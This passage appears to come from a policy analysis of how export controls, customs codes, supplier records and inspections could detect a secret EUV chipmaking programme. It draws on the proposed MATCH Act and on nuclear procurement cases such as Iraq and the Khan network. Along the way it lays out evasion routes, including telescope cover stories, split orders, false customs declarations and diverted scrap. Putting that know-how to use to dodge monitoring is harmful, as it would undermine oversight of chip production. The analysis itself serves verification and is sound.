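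The same US list specifies when an unfinished firearm part becomes controlled. It covers a barrel blank once someone has chambered or rifled it. Neither 3B001 nor 6A004 has a comparable rule for mirrors. A block of glass ground to the curve of a particular scanner mirror could reasonably count as a specially designed component, but a plain disc of the same glass probably could not, and its seller would normally classify it as EAR99.

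This gap is understandable, because a rule covering all low-expansion glass would burden observatories, gyroscope makers and mask companies. A narrower entry could use the ZEISS patent's specifications for volume, zero-crossing temperature and uniformity. Officials would then see orders for mirror-grade blanks without reading every order for telescope glass. They would still have to distinguish mirror makers from mask companies.

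### Machines, instruments and know-how

The limits for finishing machines in 2B002 are far looser than EUV requires. A machine that shapes a surface to 1 micrometre is about 11,000 times less accurate than a production mirror needs. The entry includes magnetorheological and ion-beam finishing, so it should cover most of the specialised machines a program would want to import, but officials would have to pick out a lithography project from many ordinary licence applications.

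For interferometers, the 2 nm limit in 6B004 works better. It covers instruments that can reliably test an EUV mirror but not typical catalogue models, so a licence application for one is some evidence of the buyer's ambitions. However, the usual text refers to complete equipment, not to every laser, camera or lens that might go into a home-built interferometer.

A separate entry, 6A004.f, covers instruments that measure a changing wavefront at least 1,000 times a second. Opticians test EUV mirrors by averaging slow, careful measurements, so speed is a poor indicator of whether an instrument is useful for this work.

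The US list names machines designed to deposit reflectors on EUV masks, but not machines that coat projection mirrors or collectors. A broader entry, 3B991.a, covers equipment for making optical elements, but it seems to be limited to elements for the electronic devices listed in two other entries. Even if it applied to mirror coaters, few exports would need a licence.

Know-how is controlled under separate entries from the mirrors. Exporting technology for making large aspheres requires a licence for nearly every country, a stricter rule than for the mirrors themselves. 6E003 covers know-how for very uniform coatings at least 500 mm wide, but only if the coating loses less than 0.5% of the light. EUV coatings lose about 30%, so 6E003 does not cover the know-how for making them. 3E001, the general rule for technology used to make 3B001 equipment, is more relevant.

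### One mirror order worked through

Suppose a buyer in China asks an American company for a polished aspheric mirror 300 mm wide, a spare blank of the same size and an interferometer to test the mirror.

The mirror is too small for 6A004.e, however well the company has polished it. If its drawing matches a position in an EUV projection system, it is a scanner component under 3B001 and needs a licence. A mirror of the same size and accuracy that a synchrotron laboratory ordered for its own instrument would probably match no entry. The classification depends on the mirror's design and purpose, although its accuracy might prompt a careful seller to ask about them.

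The blank, a plain disc 50 mm thick, has a volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres. It has no reflector and is not meant for space, so it is probably EAR99. If so, the list alone would not require a licence for it, even if the mirror in the same order needed one.

The interferometer would meet the 6B004 limits, and so need a licence, if it had an aperture of more than 10 cm and was designed to measure curved surfaces to within 2 nm. A general-purpose model without that accuracy would probably fall outside the entry.

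These answers could change depending on the buyer. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC are on the Entity List, a US register of restricted organisations, so selling either company even the blank would require a licence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, officials currently have to assess each subsidiary and affiliate separately. That is a weakness when related companies trade under different names, as Yuliangsheng and Aishengna do.

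End-use rules can also require a licence because of what the buyer plans to make, but only if the seller knows the plan or officials have warned the seller. If the buyer claims to be making telescope mirrors and the seller has no reason to doubt it, the seller may never apply for a licence. A written specification that no telescope needs would give the seller a reason to ask.

The US licence requirement for scanners and their parts applies to shipments "to or within" the embargoed countries, so in principle it covers the resale inside China of any part subject to US law. But a dealer in Shenzhen is unlikely to apply for a licence, and American officials have little means of noticing the sale.

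### Europe, Japan and countries outside the Wassenaar group

The US list applies mainly to American goods and to foreign goods with a sufficient connection to American technology, so European law matters more for ZEISS mirrors and SCHOTT glass. The EU's common list repeats the Wassenaar entries under the same codes, including those for scanners, their specially designed components, large aspheres and precision interferometers. It has no obvious entry for uncoated low-expansion blanks, which is also the main gap in the American list.

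Under EU rules, a company needs authorisation to send a listed item to any country outside the Union, although a general authorisation covers most shipments to a few close partners. A German company would therefore need permission to send a scanner mirror to some countries for which the US list requires none. But EU rules for unlisted goods concentrate on weapons, military uses and surveillance, so a German seller that suspects a blank is for a civilian chip project might have no automatic duty to apply for a licence.

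Germany and the Netherlands have added national controls, mostly on chipmaking machines, chips and quantum technology. In 2023 the Dutch extended their restrictions on sales to China from EUV scanners to the best DUV machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. These controls cover complete machines much more than the glass and instruments needed to make optics.

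Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its controls in 2023, including machines that deposit reflectors on EUV masks. Japan's older entries follow the Wassenaar list. The US has in turn copied some of its partners' measures. *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, describes its controls as "consistent with controls implemented by international partners".

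China, Taiwan, Israel and Singapore are outside the Wassenaar group. Taiwan and Israel keep national controls similar to those of its members, so membership is a poor measure of how strictly a country controls exports. China has its own export controls, but they would not help foreign officials see a purchase from a Chinese glassmaker. Russia is a member and can block new entries to the common list, because changes need unanimous agreement. A group of willing governments would probably find it easier to add a control on mirror-grade blanks to their own lists.

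### The MATCH Act

A bill before the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would force American and allied export controls to match more closely. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, an early amendment left DUV immersion lithography as the only equipment the bill would ban from all of China. EUV scanners are already barred from China.

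The bill would also restrict what suppliers can provide to certain Chinese companies, including spare parts, repairs and technical support. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reports that officials would have a policy of denying servicing licences. American toolmakers already face such limits. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service machines in Chinese plants, even models they can no longer sell there.

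Public accounts differ on which companies the bill names. Tom's Hardware lists SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, the chipmaker Hua Hong, and Huawei. ChinaTalk mentions SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and any Chinese plant that makes advanced chips, but not Hua Hong or Huawei by name. The difference matters for EUV because Huawei reportedly coordinates the Shenzhen project. If the bill covers Huawei and its affiliates, it could cut off spare parts to companies in the project.

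None of these accounts mentions optical components separately. A replacement lens for a scanner at SMIC would presumably count as a spare part, but the bill does not appear to add controls on low-expansion blanks or polishing machines. It would largely not affect an order of glass for an independent research institute.

Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, which could be extended by 90 days. If they did not, the US would apply its own rules to their companies' equipment. The Dutch foreign ministry objects to this reach beyond US borders, and a spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). In late November, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said his government was working to stop the bill. The bill's sponsors hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, and in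 early December Congress had not yet decided.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of its own machines. A servicing ban could also make foreign optics easier to obtain inside China. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times, says unserviced ASML machines would probably go to Aishengna, which could take them apart. By one estimate, Chinese plants have at least 340 DUV machines. The ban would also remove ASML's engineers from the plants, where they might notice a missing lens.

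## How well trade and supplier records would show the purchases

Licence applications cover only listed goods, and a plain blank of low-expansion glass is generally not listed. But every lawful import produces a customs declaration, and the supplier has a file on each order. These records would expose a clandestine program only if their entries for EUV-grade optics differ from those for ordinary optics.

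### What the records contain

Customs statistics are public, but they combine traders' declarations into totals by type of goods, country and month. The Dutch statistics office, in *Dutch exports to China up again while Germany's have fallen* (CBS, 2025), puts machinery exports to China at €11.7 billion for January to November 2024, a figure that combines ASML's scanners with all other machinery. More detailed tables split the total by customs code but do not list the buyers.

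Shipment-level data can name the exporter and importer. Commercial vendors such as Tradeint compile these data from bills of lading and from the customs records of countries that release them. Tradeint's *China Export Data for Semiconductor Equipment Parts Under HS Code 848690* also lists value, weight, quantity and ports among its fields. A sample record in its *HS Code Export Data of Germany History Records* even gives the part number of a single mechanical seal. A truthful entry this detailed for a scanner mirror would be very revealing. But coverage is patchy. The United States, for instance, releases manifests for sea cargo but not for air cargo, and a delicate mirror would probably travel by air. Company names can also mislead. The exporters that Tradeint lists for chip-equipment parts include a garment company in Guangzhou.

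Licence files hold far more detail, but governments publish little of it. Reuters' *Dutch government excludes most ASML sales to China* (2025) reported that the Netherlands omits billions of euros of ASML's sales from its public figures on dual-use exports. The policy dates from September 2023, according to *Dutch government omits ASML's China sales from sensitive goods export data*, and ASML does not say which types of machine it sells in each region. Dutch licensing officials can read the licence files, but parliament, researchers and foreign inspectors cannot.

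The supplier has the most information about a purchase. Its order book contains the drawing, the thermal-expansion specification, the test report and the delivery address. Its correspondence also covers enquiries that never became orders, and may be the only record of a strange request that a salesperson turned down. Service logs show who asked for a spare part or a recalibration, sometimes years after the sale. Outsiders normally need the company's consent or a legal order to see any of these records.

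### Which customs codes cover the optics

Nearly all countries use the same six-digit codes for traded goods, and many add digits of their own. Importers who are unsure of a code can ask for a ruling, and the published rulings show that a mirror's code changes several times between the glassworks and the scanner.

*Astrosital Glass ceramic ingots* (US Customs and Border Protection, 1990) concerned low-expansion glass-ceramic from Russia, which the importer described as material for optical mirrors. Officials put it under heading 7001, glass in the mass, partly because they thought it was unlikely to be optically worked. A blank ground towards its final shape might fall under 7014, which covers unfinished optical elements. The US tariff line for Astrosital also excludes fused silica, so titania-doped glass such as ULE probably falls under a different line.

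Once polished, the glass falls under chapter 90, which covers instruments. In *The tariff classification of Core Optic Components from Australia* (1997), the same agency classified 20 polished discs of fused silica for the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO under 9001.90, unmounted optical elements. The discs were 25 cm wide and 10 cm thick, about the size of an EUV projection mirror, and had not yet been coated, so polished EUV mirrors shipped before coating could look identical to them on a customs form.

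Customs officials have placed components made for lithography scanners under tariff codes for chipmaking equipment. *The tariff classification of a Vacuum Vessel Housing and an Elliptical Collector* (2012) put an EUV collector and its aluminium housing under 8486.90, which covers parts for chipmaking machines. *The tariff classification of an EUV lithography system drive laser module* (2025) gave the same code to a laser module for ASML's EUV source. But *The tariff classification of a Starlith Lens Apparatus* (2016) classified a complete ZEISS projection lens for a DUV scanner as a machine in its own right, under 8486.20.

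Even honest importers can mistake a part for a machine. In February 2026, ASML's lawyer argued that a module that corrects wavefront errors inside a DUV lens was also a machine. The following month, US officials ruled in *The tariff classification of a lens manipulator module from Germany* (2026) that it was a part. A complete EUV projection system would presumably be classified the same way as the ZEISS lens. A loose projection mirror could plausibly be classified under 8486.90 or as ordinary optics, depending on how the importer described it.

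Interferometers share a customs code with many other optical measuring instruments. *The tariff classification of Wavefront Metrology Tooling from Japan* (2009) placed Nikon's portable tool for checking the wavefront of its lithography machines under that code. In Britain, HMRC's *Information for ruling 600012721* (2025) put bare quartz substrates for chip masks under 7006, and its *Information for ruling 600011366* put coated glass for chip production under 7020.

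The table also includes trade figures from a database that republishes the American rulings, and from TrendEconomy's *World Merchandise Exports and Imports by Commodity (HS)* and OEC's *900290 (Harmonized System 1992 for 6-digit)* and *Machines and apparatus of heading 8486*.

| Item | Code | Ordinary goods under the same code | Size of the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw glass-ceramic | 7001.00.20 (US) | other unworked glass | US imports of $3.2 million a month |
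| Polished mirror, unmounted | 9001.90 | prisms, filters, many lenses | world exports of $8.36 billion in 2023 |
| Polished mirror, mounted | 9002.90 | optical elements for other instruments | world trade of $3.17 billion in 2023 |
| Interferometer | 9031.49 | other optical measuring instruments | US imports of $132.4 million a month |
| Collector and other scanner parts | 8486.90 | parts for every kind of chipmaking machine | world trade of $29.4 billion in 2023 |
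| Complete projection system | 8486.20 | all machines for making chips | – |

None of these codes depends on thermal expansion, figure error or roughness. VATupdate's *Correlation table linking dual use and customs codes* (2020) reports that the European Commission publishes a table matching entries on its dual-use list to customs codes. The table helps customs officers decide which parcels to question, but a match doesn't show that the goods are restricted, because one code can cover both restricted and unrestricted goods. In its guidance, the Government of Slovenia warns exporters that the sanctions rules define dual-use items by technical description and that an item may be restricted even if the rules don't list its code.

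### Whether a purchase would stand out in the figures

Prices for EUV mirrors are not public, so any test has to assume one. If a program imported 200 finished mirrors over five years and declared each at $1 million, its imports would average $40 million a year, or 0.14% of world trade under customs code 8486.90. Trade under that code fell by $4.2 billion between 2022 and 2023, about a hundred times as much, so nobody could find the mirrors in the total.

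The optics codes cover less trade. China imported $824 million of mounted optics under 9002.90 in 2023, so an extra $40 million would raise its imports by 5%. Germany exported $495 million worldwide, so the same purchase would raise its exports by 8%. An analyst might notice the increase, but telescope parts or laser optics could cause one just as easily.

Of these trades, raw glass has the least other business in which to hide a purchase. A program that bought 120 blanks a year at $20,000 each would spend $2.4 million, about 6% of annual US imports under the Astrosital code. The US figure only gives a sense of scale, since such a program would more likely import into another country. If that country normally imported almost no low-expansion glass, the purchases would raise its imports by a larger percentage.

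Price per kilogram is a better clue than total value. The EU exported €111.9 billion of goods under heading 8486 between January 2022 and March 2026, weighing 117.3 million kg, according to TheTradeHub. That averages €954 per kilogram. A 7 kg mirror declared at $1 million would cost more than a hundred times as much per kilogram. A customs officer with access to individual declarations could search for such outliers. Monthly totals usually hide them, except when two countries trade so little under a code that one shipment makes up the whole month's total. A false declaration, such as "glass sample, $500", defeats either method unless someone opens the crate.

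### How many blanks a secret fleet would use

Suppose a clandestine program wants 20 scanners, each with six projection mirrors and four illuminator mirrors, all made of low-expansion glass. It needs 20 × 10 = 200 finished mirrors. If one blank in three becomes a usable mirror, it needs

200 / (1/3) = 600 blanks

The success rate is a guess, but a plausible one for a newcomer. The Japanese group behind the HiNA research tool made three pairs of mirrors before it had one with a wavefront error below 1 nm. If half the blanks succeed, the total falls to 400 blanks, and if one in five does, it rises to 1,000. If the illuminators can use silicon, 120 finished mirrors and 360 blanks are enough. The program might also repolish some rejects instead of scrapping them. The estimate leaves out collectors and spare mirrors, and it assumes that the program buys every blank abroad.

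The best-known civilian order for such glass has a similar number of pieces. SCHOTT cast 949 Zerodur segments for the main mirror of the Extremely Large Telescope, which the European Southern Observatory (ESO) is building in Chile. ESO's *The 949th ELT mirror segment is cast and ready to take shape* lists 798 segments for the mirror itself, 133 for use during maintenance and 18 more spares, though SCHOTT describes those 18 as validation blanks. SCHOTT cast the first segments in 2018 and the last in 2024, or about 150 a year. A program that spread 600 blanks over five years would buy 120 a year.

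Each of the 949 segments is about 1.5 metres across and 5 cm thick, so together they contain about 170 tonnes of glass. The 600 mirror blanks, at 3,000 cubic centimetres each, would weigh about 4 tonnes, less than 3% as much.

The telescope order had one famous customer, so nobody would mistake it for a secret program. A smaller order for similar pieces would be harder to judge. A secret program could cut about a dozen discs 30 cm wide from one segment-sized blank, so 50 blanks would supply the whole fleet. It could order them as segments for a national telescope, which would look ordinary. The program would risk finding that telescope glass isn't uniform enough, though it could keep only the best regions.

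The telescope also gives an innocent reason to own finishing machines. According to ESO, the French company Safran Reosc polishes the segments and makes the last corrections with an ion beam. A company bidding for similar work could order an ion-beam machine and blanks together without arousing suspicion.

### The chance that someone notices

Suppose now that the program places its purchases in five orders, and that each has a 30% chance of making a supplier or official suspicious enough to flag it. If the five chances are independent, the probability that at least one order is flagged is

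1 − (1 − 0.30)⁵ = 0.83

The 30% is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true rate. It could well be lower, since journalists and officials learned of China's recent lithography projects mostly from people and hardly at all from trade records. At 10% per order, the chance of detecting at least one of five orders drops to 41%.

Independence is even more doubtful. A program would probably use the same front company, the same freight agent and the same story about a telescope for all five orders. If the story convinces one supplier, it is likely to convince the next. Take an even chance that the program has a good story, with which each order has a 5% chance of a flag, or a poor one, with which each has a 55% chance. The average is still 30%, but the chance of at least one flag is now

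½ × (1 − 0.95⁵) + ½ × (1 − 0.45⁵) = 0.60

In the extreme case, the orders all pass or all fail together, and five give no better chance than one.

| How the program gets its blanks | Chance of at least one flag |
|---|---|
| Five independent orders | 83% |
| Five orders with a shared story, good or poor with equal odds | 60% |
| Two independent orders, after buying the rest before monitoring began | 51% |
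| Five orders that all pass or all fail together | 30% |
| One order | 30% |
| Everything bought before monitoring began, or made at home | 0% |

Links between orders can also expose the program. Five small orders from five unknown companies might each go unnoticed, but look strange together once an analyst sees that they all went to one address. A shared address publicly linked the two Chinese lithography companies Yuliangsheng and Aishengna. But SCHOTT cannot see Corning's orders, and neither can see who bought an interferometer from Zygo, so someone has to combine the suppliers' records to find such links.

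Splitting the purchase into smaller orders helps the program less than one might expect. With 60 independent orders of ten blanks and a 2% chance of a flag on each, the chance that at least one is flagged is still 70%. It falls to 26% if the chance per order is 0.5%, which could happen if suppliers handle small orders through a web shop and nobody reviews them.

### False alarms

Suppliers would also flag some lawful orders. If they received 1,000 lawful orders over the same period and wrongly flagged 1% of them, that would make ten false flags. If they also received five orders for a secret machine and had a 30% chance of flagging each, they would correctly flag 1.5 on average, so about one flag in eight would be genuine.

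That ratio assumes a program exists. If investigators think there is a one-in-ten chance of that, the expected number of genuine flags falls to 0.15. The ten false alarms would occur with or without a program, so only about one flag in 68 would be genuine. A flag is therefore a reason to ask questions but very weak evidence of guilt.

Ten cases are few enough to investigate properly. Suppose investigators clear nine out of ten innocent buyers and identify a guilty order 80% of the time. One innocent buyer would remain under suspicion, and the chance of catching at least one of the five independent orders would fall only from 83% to 75%. The system becomes unworkable if the false-alarm rate is much higher. If suppliers flagged every order for low-expansion glass, they would never miss a guilty order, but investigators would have 1,000 cases to clear.

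### What proposed AI agreements would require

Published proposals for limiting chip production mention lithography machines but apparently not their mirrors or glass. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closest. It would have a central technical body coordinate the monitoring of chip plants and "key inputs to chip production", and the commentary names EUV machines as one such input. The stated aim is to prevent unmonitored supply chains, and a secret mirror workshop would be one. Optics would belong in the treaty's annex on definitions and monitoring methods, which does not yet exist.

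The draft treaty is stricter about equipment than about chips because chips last a few years, while equipment can keep producing them for much longer. Members could normally sell each other AI chips, but a transfer of AI chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of the whole executive council, which would weigh the risk that the buyer might divert it or leave the treaty. A mirror-polishing line is one step further back in the supply chain and would give a departing member the means to build more scanners. The draft does not make clear whether such a line, or even a mirror, would count as chipmaking equipment.

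*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes chain-of-custody records, in which companies document each transfer and storage of components along the chip supply chain. It also suggests inspections, including inventory audits, to confirm that a plant has the capacity it claims. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes restricting access to EUV machines and to materials such as silicon wafers, and watching for new chip plants.

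Koopmanschap and Barten survey eight proposals, of which six would track chip production, three would inspect chip plants and only two would use financial intelligence. They expect that tracking chipmaking equipment as well would become more useful if small, covert plants became feasible. They also point out that tracking new chips does not find old ones, so an agreement has to locate existing stocks when it begins. Tracking new blanks would not find old ones either, which is why the last row of the table above shows zero.

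### Four ways to improve the odds

Supplier declarations would raise the chance of a flag the most. Each glassmaker would report any order above a certain size that specifies a zero crossing near 30 °C or an unusually uniform CTE, and an analyst would compare reports from all of them. If this doubled the chance of flagging each order to 60%, the chance of flagging at least one of five independent orders would be 99%. A buyer could still order telescope glass and select suitable pieces from it, which the specification would not reveal. Detecting that would require reports on quantities of good telescope glass.

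Declarations depend on the glassmaker's honesty. Not counting waste, the 4 tonnes in the estimate would fit into two ingots of the size that Feilihua, the Chinese quartz-glass company, says it makes in pure silica. If a government told its own glassmaker to leave two ingots out of its declaration, foreign suppliers' reports would show nothing unusual.

Serial numbers suit finished mirrors, including those in retired scanners. They work less well for glass, since a mask company slices one block into many substrates and a polisher may grind the number away. Suppliers could mark the edge of each blank and require the buyer to log every cut, but they would be relying on the buyer to keep the log accurately.

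Scher and colleagues propose a rule for AI chips that could easily extend to scanner optics. A broken or surplus chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, and nobody could resell its components without permission. If the rule covered EUV mirrors, builders of a secret machine could not get salvaged mirrors from owners who obeyed it.

Inspectors could test a buyer's story directly with end-use visits. If they visited 50 of about 1,000 buyers at random, they would have roughly a 23% chance of reaching at least one of five guilty ones. Visiting only the dozen or so flagged buyers would take a quarter of the effort and reach a guilty one far more often. But a visit might not expose a guilty buyer, because a workshop polishing discs for a "telescope" looks much the same whatever the discs are for, unless someone measures the curves or asks where the last 50 blanks went.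 A country that is hiding scanners can also turn the inspectors away, although a refusal would be informative.

Accounting for blanks would answer the question about the last 50. Every blank a buyer has received should be in stock, in a finished mirror or in the scrap bin. Scrap is the weak point, because a workshop that loses 20 blanks out of 100 can report losing 30 and pass the other ten to a secret program. The program would need a dozen cooperative workshops of that size to get 120 blanks a year this way. Inspectors could prevent this by asking to see the broken pieces before anyone throws them out.

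Blanks should be counted as well as weighed. Grinding turns part of every blank into sludge, so the weights never balance exactly. A 1% discrepancy in the glass for the Extremely Large Telescope would equal the weight of about 250 EUV mirror blanks. Even a perfect count would miss glass bought before the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to declare their existing AI chips. A similar declaration for glass would be harder to check, because blanks need no electricity and can be stored in any warehouse.

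### Cost and confidentiality

Reporting the purchases would take little work. If each of 1,000 orders took two hours to report, that would be 2,000 hours, or about one full-time job across the whole industry. Delays could be a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues want 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips. An observatory could wait that long for glass, but a chip plant that needs a replacement collector could not. Their draft allows emergency transfers of chips, with notice afterwards, when safety or security requires them, and a rule for mirrors would need a similar exception for repairs.

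Suppliers would worry more about their secrets. A mask company's glass orders give some indication of how many masks it expects to sell. Orders for gyroscopes and satellite mirrors can reveal military plans, and a government might forbid its companies to share them with a foreign body. Even an open government can be reluctant to disclose sales, as the Dutch government was when it decided to withhold most of ASML's sales to China from public figures. A supplier that reports its customers may also lose them to one that doesn't, most obviously to Chinese and Russian glassmakers if they stayed outside the system.

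As a compromise, companies could report to their own governments, which would pass on only the number of blanks in each grade and release names if the numbers didn't match. This would protect most commercial secrets, but it would put the government suspected of hiding scanners in charge of its own count. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. For glass, this would probably require foreign inspectors inside the glassworks to count ingots as they leave the furnace.

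## What nuclear procurement monitoring caught and missed

Governments have spent decades trying to find secret nuclear weapons programs through their purchases. Like a scanner program, a nuclear program needs precise equipment, much of which also has civilian uses. The historical record is uneven. *Preventing Illegal Exports* points out that of the countries that have illicitly sought nuclear weapons, only Iraq has described its purchasing in detail. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked Iraq's account against supplier, trade and intelligence records. Accounts of the other cases rely more on news reports and official statements, and any undetected program is missing from the record.

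### Iraq's electromagnetic plant

After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to uranium enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. It studied several methods and rejected gaseous diffusion, partly because officials feared the purchases would attract attention. Its main choice was electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), which the United States had used during the Second World War. In EMIS, a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions, and the lighter uranium-235 curves slightly more than the rest, so a collector can catch it separately.

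Hardly anyone outside Iraq expected a country to revive electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS). Davis and Kay, who served on the inspection teams in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, write in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that everything EMIS required was uncontrolled and available to any research laboratory. They leave open whether the sheer quantities should have made intelligence agencies suspicious.

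According to *EMIS Procurement*, a 2003 case study by the Institute for Science and International Security, Iraq bought more than 5,600 tonnes of soft iron for its magnets from six European companies. Much of the iron arrived in rough form for Iraqi factories to machine, so its purpose was as hard to recognise as that of a plain glass blank. Iraq also copied foreign power supplies, importing only about 40 of the nearly 1,500 that its first plant needed. The purchase that worried Iraqi officials was 800 tonnes of hollow copper conductor, because it was so specialised, but the Finnish supplier apparently never voiced any suspicion.

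Iraq was also developing centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Many of the goods needed for this were on control lists, but Davis and Kay report that inspectors still found plenty of special steel, carbon-fibre rotors and metal-forming machines. Some of the machines had attachments that fitted only centrifuge parts, which left little doubt about their purpose. The null optics used to test a scanner mirror would be just as revealing, but only to someone who looked at the drawing.

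Export controls did slow some of Iraq's other weapons programs. New controls in the 1980s caused shortages of chemicals and equipment, and stopped Iraq from buying fermenters for a biological weapons plant, according to *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005) by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that later took over inspections of Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs.

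No purchase exposed the EMIS program. During the war, a US aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at a large building at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and hundreds of people rushed to remove equipment from it. This showed that the site was important, but analysts thought it might be for centrifuges or missiles until May 1991, when a defector said he had worked as an engineer on a huge EMIS project. The following month, inspectors arrived at a military compound without notice and photographed about 100 trucks carrying EMIS equipment away. Iraq then admitted to the program, nine years after it had begun.

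When the war began, eight of the 70 separators planned for Tarmiya's main building were running. At full output, the plant could have made enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. Iraq had developed the early equipment at Tuwaitha, a site where IAEA inspectors were already checking two reactors. The inspectors were there to account for declared nuclear material, not to search the other buildings. An undeclared scanner in a declared chip plant could escape notice in the same way.

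The physicist André Gsponer says he concluded in 1979 that Iraq intended to use EMIS, but he did not write a report on this until 1995 (Gsponer 2001). If he is right, an expert could have recognised the signs, but no government appears to have acted on them.

### The Khan network and the ship bound for Libya

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a scientist, bought enrichment equipment abroad for Pakistan and later sold the technology to other countries. openDemocracy dates his first major deal to 1987, when Iranian officials paid around $3 million for a set of designs. Libya placed a much bigger order in the mid-1990s. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* describes it as a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges, for which his network had to buy or make about a million parts.

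The network did not depend on the established makers of enrichment equipment. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* reports that investigators later identified about half a dozen workshops that made or assembled components. The best known was Scomi Precision Engineering in Malaysia. Its parent company said the factory had sent four shipments of parts to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003, according to OODA Loop's *Malaysian Company Tied to Nuclear Trade Network*.

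In late September 2003, American and British intelligence services discovered that a German freighter, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, according to senior US officials cited in HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* (2003). With help from the German government and the ship's owner, they diverted it to the Italian port of Taranto, where investigators found several thousand components. In DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*, a US spokesman credits the Proliferation Security Initiative, a group of countries that cooperate to stop such shipments.

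That cooperation made the seizure possible, but the alert came from intelligence work. OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation* says that the CIA had penetrated the Malaysian factory and that satellites tracked the cargo from there. It is unclear when the agency gained this access. Urs Tinner oversaw production at the factory, and some reports say he was working for the CIA as early as 2000 or 2001. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* says that Swiss prosecutors date his formal relationship with the agency to 2003. If the earlier date is right, the CIA may have known about the factory before its first consignment left. Either way, the seizure came some 16 years after Khan's first sale to Iran.

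The seizure exposed other parts of the network. It led to a raid in Johannesburg, where police found a system designed to operate 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. The seizure also put pressure on Libya, which renounced its weapons programs that December.

Even with an insider, satellites and a seized ship, the authorities missed a container of parts sent by the network. It reached Libya in March 2004, while UN inspectors were already working there, and Libya itself disclosed it. Business Recorder says the parts came from Turkey, but Mail & Guardian says they came from Malaysia.

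### The UN's monitoring of Iraq's imports

The nuclear precedent that most resembles what a chip agreement would need is the UN's mechanism for monitoring Iraq's imports. After 1991, the UN required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It also banned most trade with Iraq, but it needed a way to monitor dual-use imports once it relaxed the ban. The Security Council unanimously adopted a monitoring mechanism on 27 March 1996, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves Export/Import Monitoring Mechanism* (1996).

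The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 7 December 1995* (1995) sets out how the monitoring of Iraq's imports worked. Before a listed item left for Iraq, both Iraq and the supplier's government had to tell a joint UN and IAEA office in New York what it was, who was selling it and who would use it. The office gave each transaction a number so that it could match the two notices. Most sales did not need the office's approval. But if inspectors found a listed item in Iraq that nobody had reported, they would presume that Iraq had bought it for a banned purpose.

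The UN Security Council imposed the duty to report in a resolution, which made it binding on every country. Inspectors could label equipment as it arrived, check later that it was still in place, and search any port or building without notice. The office also compared the quantities Iraq imported with what its civilian industries could use.

From 1996 until they left in 1998, inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had diverted any declared import to a banned program, but they did find several listed items that nobody had declared. According to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, Iraq said it had bought these foreign goods from private traders on the "local market". ZEISS lenses may have reached a Chinese machine through a similar resale. In both cases, import records would not have shown the last sale.

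The system became much weaker after the inspectors left. Supplier governments kept sending notices, but Iraq stopped sending its own, and nobody could check what arrived. Between 1999 and 2002, Iraq imported at least 380 missile engines through trading companies. It used some imports from those years to build missiles that UNMOVIC ruled illegal in February 2003, a few months after inspections resumed.

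Supplier records were most useful once inspectors knew what to look for. In Iraq, they found packaging from growth medium, which is used to culture bacteria, and traced it to a foreign supplier. The supplier told them which types Iraq had bought and how much. The inspectors confronted Iraq with the figures, and in 1995, four years after inspections began, it admitted to parts of its biological weapons program.

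UNMOVIC (2006) reported that the import monitoring gave "a high degree of confidence" that Iraq had not diverted dual-use goods. The commission was assessing a system it had helped to run, and its reports leave out nuclear goods. Its main conclusion was that export licences based on a buyer's written promise were not enough without import notices and visits to the buyer. This is persuasive despite these limits, because Iraq's behaviour changed when the inspectors left.

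### Companies that report suspicious enquiries to the IAEA

The IAEA had picked up weak signs of nuclear activity in Libya before 2003 but did not know whether they were important. In November 2004, it set up a unit to bring together everything it knew about covert nuclear trade. Tarvainen, who headed the unit, explains in *Unfair Trade* (2009) that a secret program has to buy sensitive items on the open market and so leaves traces.

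The most useful trace may be an order that a company turned down, which appears in no customs record. In 2006, the IAEA began asking governments and companies to report such orders and refused export licences. It had contacted about 20 states by the end of 2007, and several were providing information by 2009.

All of this was voluntary. An IAEA committee had considered whether the agency's board should ask every member state for trade data, but could not agree. The 45 countries then in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, told each other when they refused an export licence but did not regularly tell the IAEA.

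Tarvainen does not name a program that the unit discovered, or say how long a report takes to produce a useful lead. This may be because the IAEA promised confidentiality to the states that took part. The scheme shows that some companies and governments will share information about refused orders when asked, but there is little public evidence of how often this exposes anything. The figures are old, and cooperation may have grown since.

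### The procurement channel for Iran

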